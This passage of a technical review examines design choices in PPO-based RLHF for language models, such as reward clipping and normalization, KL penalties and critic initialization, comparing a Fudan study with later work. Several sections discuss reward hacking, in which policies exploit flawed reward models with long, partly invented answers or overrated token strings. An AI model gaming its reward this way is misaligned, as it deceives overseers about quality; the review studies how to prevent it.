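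Part I also cites Engstrom and colleagues for the view that reward clipping is useless or even harmful in traditional reinforcement learning, though their paper is weak support for it. The paper lists reward clipping among nine details of the standard PPO code, but limited computing power allowed a full test of only the first four, which don't include it. The Fudan result on clipping therefore doesn't contradict a measured finding from that ablation.

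Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalizing advantages per minibatch made little difference. Part I reports this correctly but places the study in "gaming", though all five tasks were robot control. The finding doesn't contradict Fudan's result, because Andrychowicz and colleagues tested normalization without clipping the advantages, and the severe clipping is what steadied Fudan's runs.

A small average effect can also result from large effects in opposite directions that cancel out. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) found that advantage normalization improved PPO on some simulated robots and made it worse on others. The standard deviation of the advantages dropped quickly and then leveled off on some tasks, but gradually rose on others. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore enlarges the policy's updates in the first case and shrinks them in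 the second, so normalization acts like an unplanned learning-rate schedule.

### A direct test against reward hacking

The later study closest to Fudan's conditions uses both a critic and a learned reward model. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, on about 33,000 examples from a public preference dataset. They changed how PPO processed the reward and then had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each policy's answers with those of the SFT model. These are the results on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark after one pass through the data:

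| Treatment of the reward | Win rate against the SFT model, adjusted for length | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| None (vanilla PPO) | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Subtract running mean, divide by running standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clip to within one running standard deviation of the running mean | 0% | 3,096 |
| Rescale by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Preference as Reward (PAR) | 70.8% | 1,207 |

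The two treatments most like Fudan's, running normalization and clipping, both ended in complete collapse. Every PPO run also normalized the advantages and clipped the value loss, so those measures did not prevent collapse either. When asked for presentation slides about chips in aerospace, the vanilla PPO model produced a string of technical words with almost no meaning.

PAR, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, puts the score through a sigmoid function after subtracting the score of a response from the frozen reference model:

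$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the reward model's probability that the policy's response beats the reference response. If the reference response scores 0.2, raw scores of 0.8 and 3.2 become 0.65 and 0.95. Unlike a tight clip, this preserves the order of the scores, but raising the raw score from 3.2 to 30 adds less than 0.05.

PAR may work where clipping failed partly because its reference model stays fixed, while a clip around a running mean moves with the policy. Suppose the average score rises from 0.2 to 5.2 while the standard deviation stays at 1.5. At δ = 0.3, the unclipped range moves from between −0.25 and 0.65 to between 4.75 and 5.65, and the response that scored 3.2 now gets the minimum reward instead of the maximum. The policy always gains by scoring above its own recent average, however inflated that average is. This would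 also explain why tight clipping delayed the trouble in Fudan's runs without removing its cause. Under PAR, a policy already far ahead of the reference model has little left to gain.

Part of PAR's advantage may also come from a heavier KL penalty relative to the score. PAR squeezes all scores into a range from 0 to 1, and a one-point rise in the raw score adds at most 0.25 to the reward. Because the KL coefficient stayed at 0.005, the penalty is at least four times as heavy relative to the score under PAR. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum has a similar effect when the scores span several points. Fu and colleagues found separately that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward and improved the win rate. Measuring how much of PAR's advantage comes from the heavier penalty would require a comparison with the penalty tuned separately for each method.

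Fu and colleagues prove that bounding the reward at each token keeps the variance of the total discounted reward below 1/(1 − γ)², but this is not much help here because the limit is one million at their own setting of γ = 0.999. A simpler and more useful fact is that a final reward between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25, which gives the critic a much easier target than unbounded scores.

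Fu and colleagues report that PAR's main benefit was keeping the win rate high for longer, so the exact moment of stopping mattered less. It did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. In a second pass through the data, PAR's win rate held up while the minimum-maximum method's fell. The team also trained four base models on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Without reward shaping, PPO ended in reward hacking on three of them, and the win rate on Gemma2-9B dropped to zero. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with or without PAR, so the need for it depends on the model.

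### When the standard deviation gets small

Normalization can also cause instability. As a policy masters its training prompts, the rewards become more alike and the advantages shrink, so the updates should shrink too. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation enlarges the updates again, along with any noise left in the estimates.

*How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020) reports that normalizing advantages harmed agents learning to navigate, and suggests two causes: small standard deviations early in training and noisy minibatch estimates later on. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) also found a problem late in training, in a language model trained with PPO and a critic. The normalized advantages kept growing as the policy approached the best reward it could get. Without normalization, the training reward was about the same, but the model did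 better on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested the effect of dividing by the standard deviation separately. They trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, without a critic or a KL penalty, on mathematics problems whose answers a program checked. On easy problems, where nearly all answers soon became correct, removing the division made training more stable and effective. On hard problems, where rewards stayed varied, removing it made little difference. This is because the division magnifies advantages when rewards barely vary. If 99% of the answers in a batch earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and each wrong answer gets an advantage of about −10 instead of −1.

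This doesn't carry over directly to a learned reward model. Two correct answers to a mathematics problem both earn exactly 1, but a reward model may give two equally good chat responses 2.31 and 2.34. If they are the only two responses in a group, normalization turns this meaningless gap into the largest possible contrast, +1 and −1. A program that checks answers also doesn't overrate long or confident ones the way Fudan's reward model did, so stability on mathematics doesn't show that a method would stay stable with such a reward model, where vanilla PPO failed.

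### Whose average?

The number of responses used to compute the mean and standard deviation also matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends large batches partly because statistics from small minibatches are noisy. For 32 independent values, the standard error of the mean is 18% of their standard deviation, and for 1,024 it is 3%. Fudan's minibatches contained thousands of tokens, but all tokens in a response depend on the same final score, so 32 is closer to the effective sample size.

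How rewards are normalized matters more without a critic, because the mean reward replaces the critic's prediction. GRPO computes the mean and standard deviation from the few responses to one prompt. Liu and colleagues got better results by subtracting that group's mean but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) normalize advantages over the whole batch, typically 1,024 responses or more. They prove that GRPO's estimate is biased for any finite group, because GRPO divides each response's advantage by a standard deviation that depends partly on that response. The bias disappears as the number of responses grows.

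In their more relevant test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against a reward model trained on about 700,000 human comparisons. REINFORCE++, with one response per prompt, scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark, and GRPO, with four, scored 46.8. GRPO's reward and KL divergence rose faster during training, which Hu and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. The final results don't support that interpretation, because GRPO scored no worse and its answers were only slightly longer, at 860 tokens against 832. The two methods also differed in both normalization and the number of responses per prompt, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

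Batch-wide normalization has a clearer advantage on tasks with checkable answers. A model trained with GRPO on 30 competition problems solved 95% of them but none of the next year's problems on the first attempt. A model trained with REINFORCE++ solved 71% of the training problems and 2.5% of the new ones on the first attempt. With 16 attempts, it solved 40% of the new problems, compared with 0.4% for the GRPO model. In a test where models used Python to solve mathematics problems, a REINFORCE++ variant that also subtracts the group mean averaged 24.1%, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO with a critic. Hu and colleagues also cite ScaleRL, a 16,000-GPU-hour study that found batch-wide normalization only "slightly superior".

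Fu and colleagues' experiments suggest that bounding the reward matters less without a critic. PAR made less difference with GRPO than with PPO, which they attribute to the critic's sensitivity to large rewards. GRPO's normalization also keeps normalized scores from exceeding 2 in groups of five, the size they used. Reward hacking still occurred with GRPO. On Llama 3.1 8B without PAR, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% as the reward kept rising. With PAR, it ended near 62%.

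Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found training without a critic less stable than PPO. They suspected that pushing the policy away from bad responses has unpredictable effects, so after normalizing the rewards for each prompt, they multiplied the negative ones by a constant α below 1. With α = 0.5, a normalized reward of −1 becomes −0.5 and a reward of 1 stays the same, so the bad response changes the policy half as much as the good one. They report more stable training and a steady increase in the training reward. But the increase alone doesn't show that training was stable, because their reward came from a learned model and reward also rose steadily in Fudan's collapsed run.

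## Is the KL penalty the setting that matters most?

Clipping the scores only delayed the collapse in the Fudan runs, so Zheng and colleagues also tried limiting the policy directly. Their central claim in Part I is that such limits decide whether PPO training stays stable, and they recommend the KL penalty over the other limits they tried. The claim is plausible for a flawed reward model like Fudan's, although nearly all the evidence for it is training curves. It doesn't hold everywhere, and several recent recipes for training on mathematics problems omit the penalty.

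### What the penalty costs

The trainer charges the penalty token by token. Each time the policy writes a token, it pays

$$\eta \,\ln \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.1. With η = 0.05, the weight in Part I, the penalty for generating that token is 0.05 × ln 5 = 0.08. The penalty can also be negative. If only one other token is possible, its probability is 0.5 under the policy and 0.9 under the reference model, so its penalty is −0.03. The policy generates each token half the time, so the average penalty is about 0.026, which is 0.05 times the KL divergence of 0.51.

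The penalty adds up over a response. At a weight of 0.05, a 200-token response with an average divergence of 0.1 per token has a total KL divergence of 20 and loses 1.0 from its reward. To make up for that loss, it has to score one point higher than the reference model's response, which by the Bradley-Terry formula means a 73% chance of winning a comparison between the two. At 0.001, the weight Anthropic used in 2022, the same response loses 0.02, and a 50.5% chance of winning is enough.

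This difference in weight explains much of why Fudan found the penalty critical and Anthropic did not. Part I overstates what Anthropic reported by citing it as having found no significant effect. Anthropic reasoned that the penalty might be unnecessary because the KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. That reasoning applies to a very light penalty, and Fudan's was 50 times as heavy. The comparison is rough because the two teams' reward models don't score on the same scale. Anthropic's reward models were also larger, up to 52 billion parameters, and may have needed less protection.

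### What happened in the Fudan runs

The difference between runs with a KL penalty (η = 0.05) and runs with score clipping was largest late in training, when the penalty visibly corrected the policy's drift. All the policy constraints led to convergence, but only the KL penalty and an entropy bonus kept training stable for long.

An appendix compares several KL penalty weights. The lighter the penalty, the higher the reward and the further the policy moves from the SFT model. As with the clipping thresholds, the setting with the highest reward isn't necessarily the best, and in Fu and colleagues' runs the heavier penalty gave the better win rate. In Fudan's comparison, some fluctuation also remained at the start of training with every weight.

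Zheng and colleagues were struck that responses improved a lot while the KL divergence stayed almost at zero, but a large gain in quality can come from choosing more often what the SFT model could already write. For example, if a policy always gives the best of four responses from the SFT model, and the scores follow a normal distribution, its average score is about one standard deviation higher than the SFT model's. The policy's KL divergence is at most ln 4 − 3/4, or 0.64, for the whole response, which is 0.003 per token over 200 tokens.

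The penalty alone would not hold the policy that close, though. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward has a simple form, which Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, also use:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\eta}$$

At η = 0.05, the optimal policy for the KL-penalized reward multiplies a response's relative probability by e²⁰, or about 485 million, for each extra point of reward. A policy near the SFT model is far from this optimum, so the low KL divergence must partly reflect slow learning and a limited number of steps. A much longer run might not stay as close to the SFT model.

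### Other ways to hold the policy back

Zheng and colleagues tested a variant of PPO that puts the reference model in the denominator of the probability ratio, as if that model had written all the responses. They liken this to training from an infinitely large store of old responses, which according to a textbook would destabilize PPO. The variant did less harm than they expected, and training fluctuated only in its later stages. Combining it with the KL penalty made training even steadier and removed the early fluctuations, but the final policy was worse.

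Clipping is a likely explanation, if it applies to the new ratio as usual. In ordinary PPO with ε = 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.10 to 0.12 on one batch and from 0.12 to 0.144 on the next. With the reference model in the denominator, the objective gives no incentive to raise it past 0.12, however many batches follow. That would stabilize the policy but also limit what it can learn.

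An entropy bonus, which needs no reference model, rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many tokens so that it doesn't settle on one stock response. When it worked, it had no clear advantage over the KL penalty, and it was far more sensitive to its settings. The trainer has to cap the bonus, and changing the cap by only 10% made runs fail. The bonus is probably more sensitive because maximizing it alone would make every token equally likely, which produces gibberish, while minimizing the KL penalty alone would return the policy to the SFT model, which at least writes fluent answers.

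Changing the range of PPO's ratio clipping had little effect, and no value made training as stable as the KL penalty did. Few tokens may have reached the limit, since the learning rate was low and each pass over a batch had only four updates. The range mattered more in *DAPO*, which took 16 updates per batch. ByteDance's researchers traced the policy's loss of variety to the upper limit. At ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can only rise to 0.012, while one at 0.9 has no effective limit. Raising the upper ε to 0.28 kept the responses more varied and increased the score on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%. This change loosened the constraint, so the result is weak evidence about whether a tighter clip could replace the KL penalty.

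### How strong is the evidence?

Part I's comparison favors the two methods that did best in it, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. The group judged stability partly by KL divergence and perplexity, but the KL penalty subtracts KL divergence from the reward, and the entropy bonus discourages low perplexity. Flat curves therefore show that both terms affect these measures as intended, but not that they prevent bad answers. Response length is a more independent check, but it shifted early in training under every method.

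Human ratings of each run could have separated the two possibilities. Zheng and colleagues describe response quality only in general terms and give no ratings for the individual constraints or weights. They also report most methods at a single setting, so a badly chosen value could make a method look worse than it is. One value can matter a lot, since the entropy bonus collapsed after a 10% change.

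In Part II, Wang and colleagues used cleaner labels and got steady runs without a KL penalty. This suggests that the penalty is needed partly because the reward model is poor, which fits Part I's evidence better than the idea that PPO on language models always needs a penalty.

### Exploits the penalty can't stop

A penalty on distance from the starting policy works only if exploiting the reward model requires moving far from that policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso treat the reward model's score as true quality plus an error. If quality and error are independent and both have light tails, like a normal distribution, and quality has no upper limit, then steadily weakening the penalty leads to policies of ever higher true quality. Heavy-tailed errors remove this guarantee, as explained earlier.

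The researchers then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, and the scores appeared mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of tokens that one of the two, Starling 7B, overrates. The best string scored 1.9 points above the average response from a Llama chat model, but the chat model would practically never write it, with a log-probability near −1,340. A policy that writes this string 1% of the time gains about 0.02 in average score, and its KL divergence is 13.35. At η = 0.05 this costs 0.67, so the exploit loses far more than it gains. At 0.001 it costs 0.013, and the exploit would pay. (PPO would hardly find this particular string, because it learns only from responses that the policy samples.)

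PPO is more likely to find exploits that the SFT model already produces now and then, and the KL penalty on these is small. Suppose the SFT model gives a long, confident and partly invented answer 10% of the time. A policy that always does so has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3, which gives a penalty of 0.12 at η = 0.05. If the reward model overrates these answers by one point, the policy gains 0.9 on average before the penalty. To cancel this gain, η would have to be about 0.4, and such a heavy penalty would also block many real improvements.

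Errors of this kind depend on quality, because the overscored answers are also worse. Kwa and his co-authors suspect that such a link explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization even though the open reward models looked light-tailed. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason RLHF works as well as it does. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) has a similar result for programs that check answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. The penalty limits how much the policy changes, and therefore how much more often it can exploit the checker, but it doesn't affect whether the change is in the right direction.

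### When a program can check the answer

The main argument for the penalty is that a reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution has this problem less, because its result doesn't depend on the reasoning before the answer. Researchers have started to drop the penalty when they train with such programs. *DAPO* dropped both the penalty and the learned reward model in March 2025, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets the penalty's weight to zero, citing such earlier work. But the version of GRPO that trained DeepSeek-R1 keeps the penalty, as does *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025), which uses it to limit drift when training data are scarce.

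*DAPO* argues for removing the KL penalty but reports no experiment on it. Its list of what each technique added as the AIME 2024 score rose from 30% to 50% does not include removing the penalty. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) directly compares training with and without the penalty on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the penalty made relatively little difference to accuracy, and whether it helped or hurt depended on the reward. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and got higher scores with lighter penalties.

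The same study found the penalty useful even with checkable answers. To save time, large training systems often use one set of machines to generate responses while another updates the policy, so the responses come from a version several updates old. Without a penalty, such runs could become unstable, and a penalty weight of just 0.005 stabilized them. Regularly replacing the reference model with a newer copy of the policy can also close the gap, according to earlier work cited by Shah and colleagues.

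The other reason for the penalty, preserving variety, also remains. If every correct answer earns a reward of 1, a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as a policy that gives many different correct answers. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as the penalty's weight approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches the starting model with all incorrect answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up in proportion. If the starting model gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and all its other answers are incorrect, these probabilities approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

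A real model usually can't represent this ideal exactly, and then a light penalty may favor the wrong compromise. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies in that example:

| Policy | Share of correct answers | Probabilities of the three correct answers | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 93% | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Lopsided | 98% | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88 | 1.22 |

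The lopsided policy gets 0.05 more reward but has 0.78 more KL divergence, so it scores higher overall whenever the penalty weight is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. Making the penalty lighter to get more correct answers can therefore reduce the variety that the penalty was supposed to protect. Dymetman suggests this may explain why a trained model often does better than the model it started from on one attempt but solves fewer problems when both are given many attempts.

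For tasks without checkable answers, the penalty remains the default. A survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, presents the penalized reward as the usual objective and justifies it on the grounds that learned reward models are imperfect. The penalty also has some experimental support. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), models trained on tasks that no program could check tended to cut their written reasoning to almost nothing, and a heavier KL penalty helped preserve it.

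### Errors in how software applies the penalty

Comparisons with and without the penalty also depend on the code. A trainer can't add up the probabilities of all possible responses, so it estimates the KL divergence from the tokens the policy happens to write. Two estimates are common, here for a single token:

$$k_1 = \ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad k_3 = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1 + \ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

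The first is the log ratio that Part I uses. The second varies less from sample to sample and is never negative. In the earlier example with two possible tokens, both have the right average:

| Token | Policy | Reference model | k₁ | k₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.61 | 0.81 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.59 | 0.21 |
| Average | | | 0.51 | 0.51 |

(*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives an estimate with even less noise. It averages over the whole vocabulary at each position, which would give 0.51 here whichever token the policy wrote.)

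A good estimate of the KL divergence can still push the policy in the wrong direction. The trainer can subtract the estimate from the reward, as in Part I, or add it to the loss and differentiate it, as in GRPO. Tang and Munos point out that the second approach generally gives the wrong gradient. The divergence depends both on the ratio of the policy's token probabilities to the reference model's and on which tokens the policy samples, but differentiating the estimate captures only the effect of the ratio.

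The two-token example shows the consequences. Let p be the policy's probability for the first token, now 0.5. The true KL divergence rises with p at a rate of 2.20, so a correct penalty should push p down with that strength. The four combinations give very different pushes, and Shah and colleagues tested all four on real models:

| Estimate | Where it goes | Push on p in the example (correct value 2.20) | Training on mathematics problems |
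|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | Reward | 2.20 | Stable |
| k₁ | Loss | 0 | Unstable |
| k₃ | Reward | 0.60 | Collapse |
| k₃ | Loss | 1.60 | Stable |

When k₁ is in the loss, the gradient contributions from the two tokens cancel on average, leaving only noise. The run therefore has no effective KL penalty, whatever weight the user sets.

Putting k₃ in the reward causes a problem with the second token, whose probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5. The log ratio gives a bonus for writing this token, which helps restore its probability. k₃ is never negative, so it penalizes this token too and lowers its probability further. When p reaches 0.9, the total push is −4.5 when it should be 4.4, and the penalty drives the policy away from the reference model. Shah and colleagues saw partial or complete collapse at every weight they tried.

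GRPO's usual choice, k₃ in the loss, is stable because it minimizes the per-token KL divergence with the two models swapped, but it did worse than using k₁, the log ratio, in the reward. At a weight of 0.05, k₁ in the reward improved the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's results by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. The Llama model gained 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences.

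Part I therefore used the version of the penalty that later worked best. Even that version's gradient becomes slightly wrong when PPO updates repeatedly on the same batch, because the policy has changed since it generated the responses. Tang and Munos found that a correct gradient matters most when the KL divergence is large, so Fudan's runs, where the divergence was near zero, may not have been sensitive to such errors. Gradient errors are a bigger concern for the debate about dropping the penalty. Tang and Munos name GRPO and the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct among the implementations that the problem might affect. If removing GRPO's usual penalty changes little, that result applies to k₃ in the loss and doesn't show whether the log ratio in the reward would have helped.

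## How should the policy and the critic be initialized?

The KL penalty ties the policy to its starting point, so the choice of starting point matters. The policy usually starts as a copy of the SFT model, and the critic as a copy of the reward model. Zheng and colleagues tried alternatives and found that the critic's starting point made little difference, but that PPO failed without supervised fine-tuning. In later work on long mathematical reasoning, by contrast, a badly initialized critic ruined training, and reinforcement learning succeeded on base models without supervised fine-tuning. Fudan's findings still look sound for short chat answers scored by a learned reward model.

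### What a copied critic gets wrong

The reward model's training loss compares scores only at the last token of finished responses, so it doesn't constrain the model's outputs at earlier tokens. The critic has to predict the final score before every token, averaged over all the ways the policy might finish. For the fragment "Hold your" from the hiccup example, a good critic predicts a score close to that of "Hold your breath", because the policy will probably write that, while a reward model scores the fragment as a useless two-word answer.

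The Fudan group therefore considered the reward model an imperfect starting point for the critic and tested two alternatives. One was to start from a copy of the SFT model with a new, randomly initialized output layer, reasoning that estimating the value of individual tokens requires basic language ability. The other was to train the critic alone until its value loss was close to zero before starting PPO.

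Critics initialized from the reward model and from the SFT model led to similar results, and differed only in numerical stability early in training. Pre-training the critic improved stability, which the group attributed to better advantage estimates.

These results aren't enough to rank the three options, though. The group tested the SFT copy on PPO-max but pre-training on vanilla PPO, because it saw the first as a simplification and the second as an added step. These two baselines differ in the KL penalty and much else. PPO-max also includes critic pre-training. If the SFT copy went through that step too, its random output layer had time to train before PPO began, so similar results would be expected.

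Part I recommends pre-training the critic instead of using learning-rate warmup. Warmup keeps the first updates small, which limits the damage from inaccurate early advantage estimates. But in Fudan's setup it slowed the critic along with the policy, so the critic gained no head start. Pre-training gives the critic that head start, but it requires generating and scoring extra responses before the policy starts to learn.

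The instruction to train until the loss nears zero is hard to follow. Part I describes the "reward model" as being optimized, but it must mean the critic. In March 2024 a user asked on OpenLMLab's GitHub *Issues* page for the project how to carry out the instruction. The loss can't reach zero on new responses, because even a perfect critic can't predict with certainty how an unfinished response will end. If a half-finished answer has an even chance of earning 1 or −1, the best prediction is 0 and the squared error is 1 either way. A loss near zero could mean that the critic has memorized its training responses.

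### When the copied critic ruins training

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) cites Part I as an example of the same practice and tests it on long chains of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a few dozen examples of the answer format. A program gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. Soon after PPO started, the responses became much shorter and accuracy on AIME problems fell.

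The program did not grade the reasoning or favor short answers, so the researchers looked at the advantages. The critic's predictions were low at the start of a response and rose toward the end, as one would expect from a model that gives incomplete text lower scores. Nearly every token therefore looked like an improvement, and the earliest tokens had the highest advantages.

This can shorten responses. Suppose the critic predicts −1.00 before the first token and 0.01 more before each later one, reaching 0.99 before token 200, and that answers are right half the time whatever their length, so the average reward is 0. If the policy stops at token 50, where the critic predicts −0.51, the end marker gets an average advantage of 0.51. If it stops at token 200, the average advantage is −0.99. PPO then trains the policy to stop early, even though short answers are no better.

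Yuan and colleagues fixed this by pre-training the critic on responses from a frozen policy, with the full final reward as the target for every token. The loss first dropped quickly, which they interpret as the critic finding the right range, and then slowly, as it learned which tokens help. The slow phase mattered. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pre-training, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect overfitting in the last case, which is another reason to distrust a target of zero loss. (They advise stopping when the value loss and the "explained variance" are both low enough. The second must be a slip, since a good critic explains a lot of the variance.)

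### How far back does the final reward reach?

The second problem the researchers identified comes from λ, which sets how quickly GAE discounts later prediction errors. An error 100 tokens ahead has a weight of λ¹⁰⁰ in the advantage, which is about 0.006 at λ = 0.95 and about 0.00003 at Fudan's 0.9. So a final reward of 1 directly adds almost nothing to the advantage of a token 100 places earlier, and the rest of that advantage comes from changes in the critic's predictions.

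This does no harm if the critic is good, because its predictions will already have moved at the token that decided the outcome. With the bad critic from the example, it matters a great deal. These are the advantages in a 200-token response that earns 1 if correct and −1 if wrong:

| Position | λ = 0.95, correct | λ = 0.95, wrong | λ = 1, correct | λ = 1, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
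| 100 tokens before the end marker | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.01 | −0.99 |
| 10 tokens before the end marker | 0.09 | −1.11 | 0.11 | −1.89 |
| End marker | 0.01 | −1.99 | 0.01 | −1.99 |

At λ = 0.95, the first half of a wrong answer gets nearly the same advantage estimates as the first half of a correct one. At λ = 1, the critic's errors still shift the estimates, but those for correct and wrong answers differ by 2 points throughout.

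The same decay can keep a bad critic bad. Many PPO programs build the critic's training target by adding the advantage to the critic's old prediction, so at λ = 0.95 an early prediction learns mostly from later predictions. Yuan and colleagues therefore set λ to 1 for the critic and kept a lower value for the policy, whose updates suffer more from noise. Combined with critic pre-training, this makes up their method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, it gave these results:

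| Critic pre-training | λ for the critic | λ for the policy | AIME problems solved on one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (plain PPO) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| Yes | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| Yes | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| Yes | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| Yes | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |

At twice the length limit, VC-PPO reached 48.8%, against 38.9% for GRPO.

Fudan compared only λ = 0 and λ = 1, and showed predictions and advantages rather than answer quality, so the comparison provides no evidence that 0.9 was a good choice. The formulas in Part I train the critic on the full reward that followed each token, which amounts to λ = 1. If the code follows these formulas, Fudan already used separate λ values for the critic and the policy, and its 0.9 for the policy was a little low compared with the values in the table.

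In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler test with a 16-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. PPO did much worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but nearly as well at λ = 1. This seems to contradict the last row of the table, where λ = 1 for the policy was the worst choice. The likely explanation is that they changed λ for the policy and the critic together, and the benefit to the critic outweighed the extra noise in the policy's updates.

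The table doesn't separate the effect of pre-training from that of λ, because no run leaves out pre-training alone. ByteDance's follow-up, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), includes such a run. *VAPO* added five further changes to PPO and trained a Qwen2.5-32B base model to a score of 60 on AIME 2024. The score was 11 without critic pre-training, 33 without separate λ values, and 5 with plain PPO. Removing pre-training lowered the score more than removing any of the other six changes, though the ablations appear to be single runs. *VAPO* also kept learning-rate warmup, whereas Part I recommended replacing warmup with pre-training.

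One of the new changes in *VAPO* adapts the policy's λ to the length l of each response:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

The weights in GAE add up to about 1/(1 − λ), which is roughly the number of future tokens that affect the advantage. The formula sets this number to 5% of the response length, so λ is 0.9 for 200 tokens, 0.99 for 2,000 and 0.999 for 20,000. The value for a 200-token chat answer, 0.9, happens to be exactly Fudan's setting. Below 20 tokens, the formula fails because λ turns negative. With λ fixed at 0.95, the score was 45.

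Fudan's shorter responses probably also explain much of why the critic's starting point mattered so little there, since the critic's errors had fewer tokens over which to build up. Fudan's critic also had a learning rate 3.3 times the policy's, compared with twice the policy's in the ByteDance runs, and the KL penalty in PPO-max limited how far the policy moved while the critic caught up. Fudan's reward model also overrated long answers, which would have countered any tendency to stop early.

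### Can PPO skip supervised fine-tuning?

Zheng and colleagues also ran PPO-max on a pretrained model without the SFT stage. The model's language ability deteriorated severely, and it earned lower rewards than the policy that started from the SFT model. Its KL divergence and perplexity needed a separate axis on the group's plots. They concluded that a supervised policy is indispensable in RLHF. The project's repository, *MOSS-RLHF*, is less strict and allows users without the unreleased Chinese SFT model to substitute "a strong base model".

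In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that reinforcement learning can start from a strong base model without SFT. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. A program rewarded correct final answers and the required format, and the prompt used a short template with instructions to reason before answering. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *VAPO* used no SFT data either, so PPO with a critic can also work from a base model.

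The base model is one reason for the different outcome. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy already sometimes produces. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. At a success rate of 15.6%, at least one of the 16 is correct 93% of the time. At 0.1%, this happens less than 2% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from most groups of answers. DeepSeek's pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages in it contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have already learned some of what SFT usually teaches.

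DeepSeek's earlier attempts with a 7-billion and a 16-billion-parameter model failed to improve on AIME, and the models' responses became repetitive as they grew longer. But model size isn't the only factor, since the same team later reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 by training Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, without SFT. The ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. Fudan's 7-billion-parameter model had no such specialization for its task.

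Fudan and DeepSeek also used different rewards. Fudan's reward model was trained on pairs of dialogue responses, but a base model often continues a prompt instead of answering it. PPO may therefore have reinforced bad continuations that the reward model overrated, while DeepSeek's answer-checking program would have assigned such text no accuracy reward.

The task also matters, because the whole response has to be good in a chat, while mathematics only requires a correct final number. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read. It scored 46.6 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, compared with 58.6 for its base model. DeepSeek-V3, trained from the same base with SFT and reinforcement learning, scored 86.1. So even the most successful run without SFT lost some of the abilities that Fudan was trying to train.

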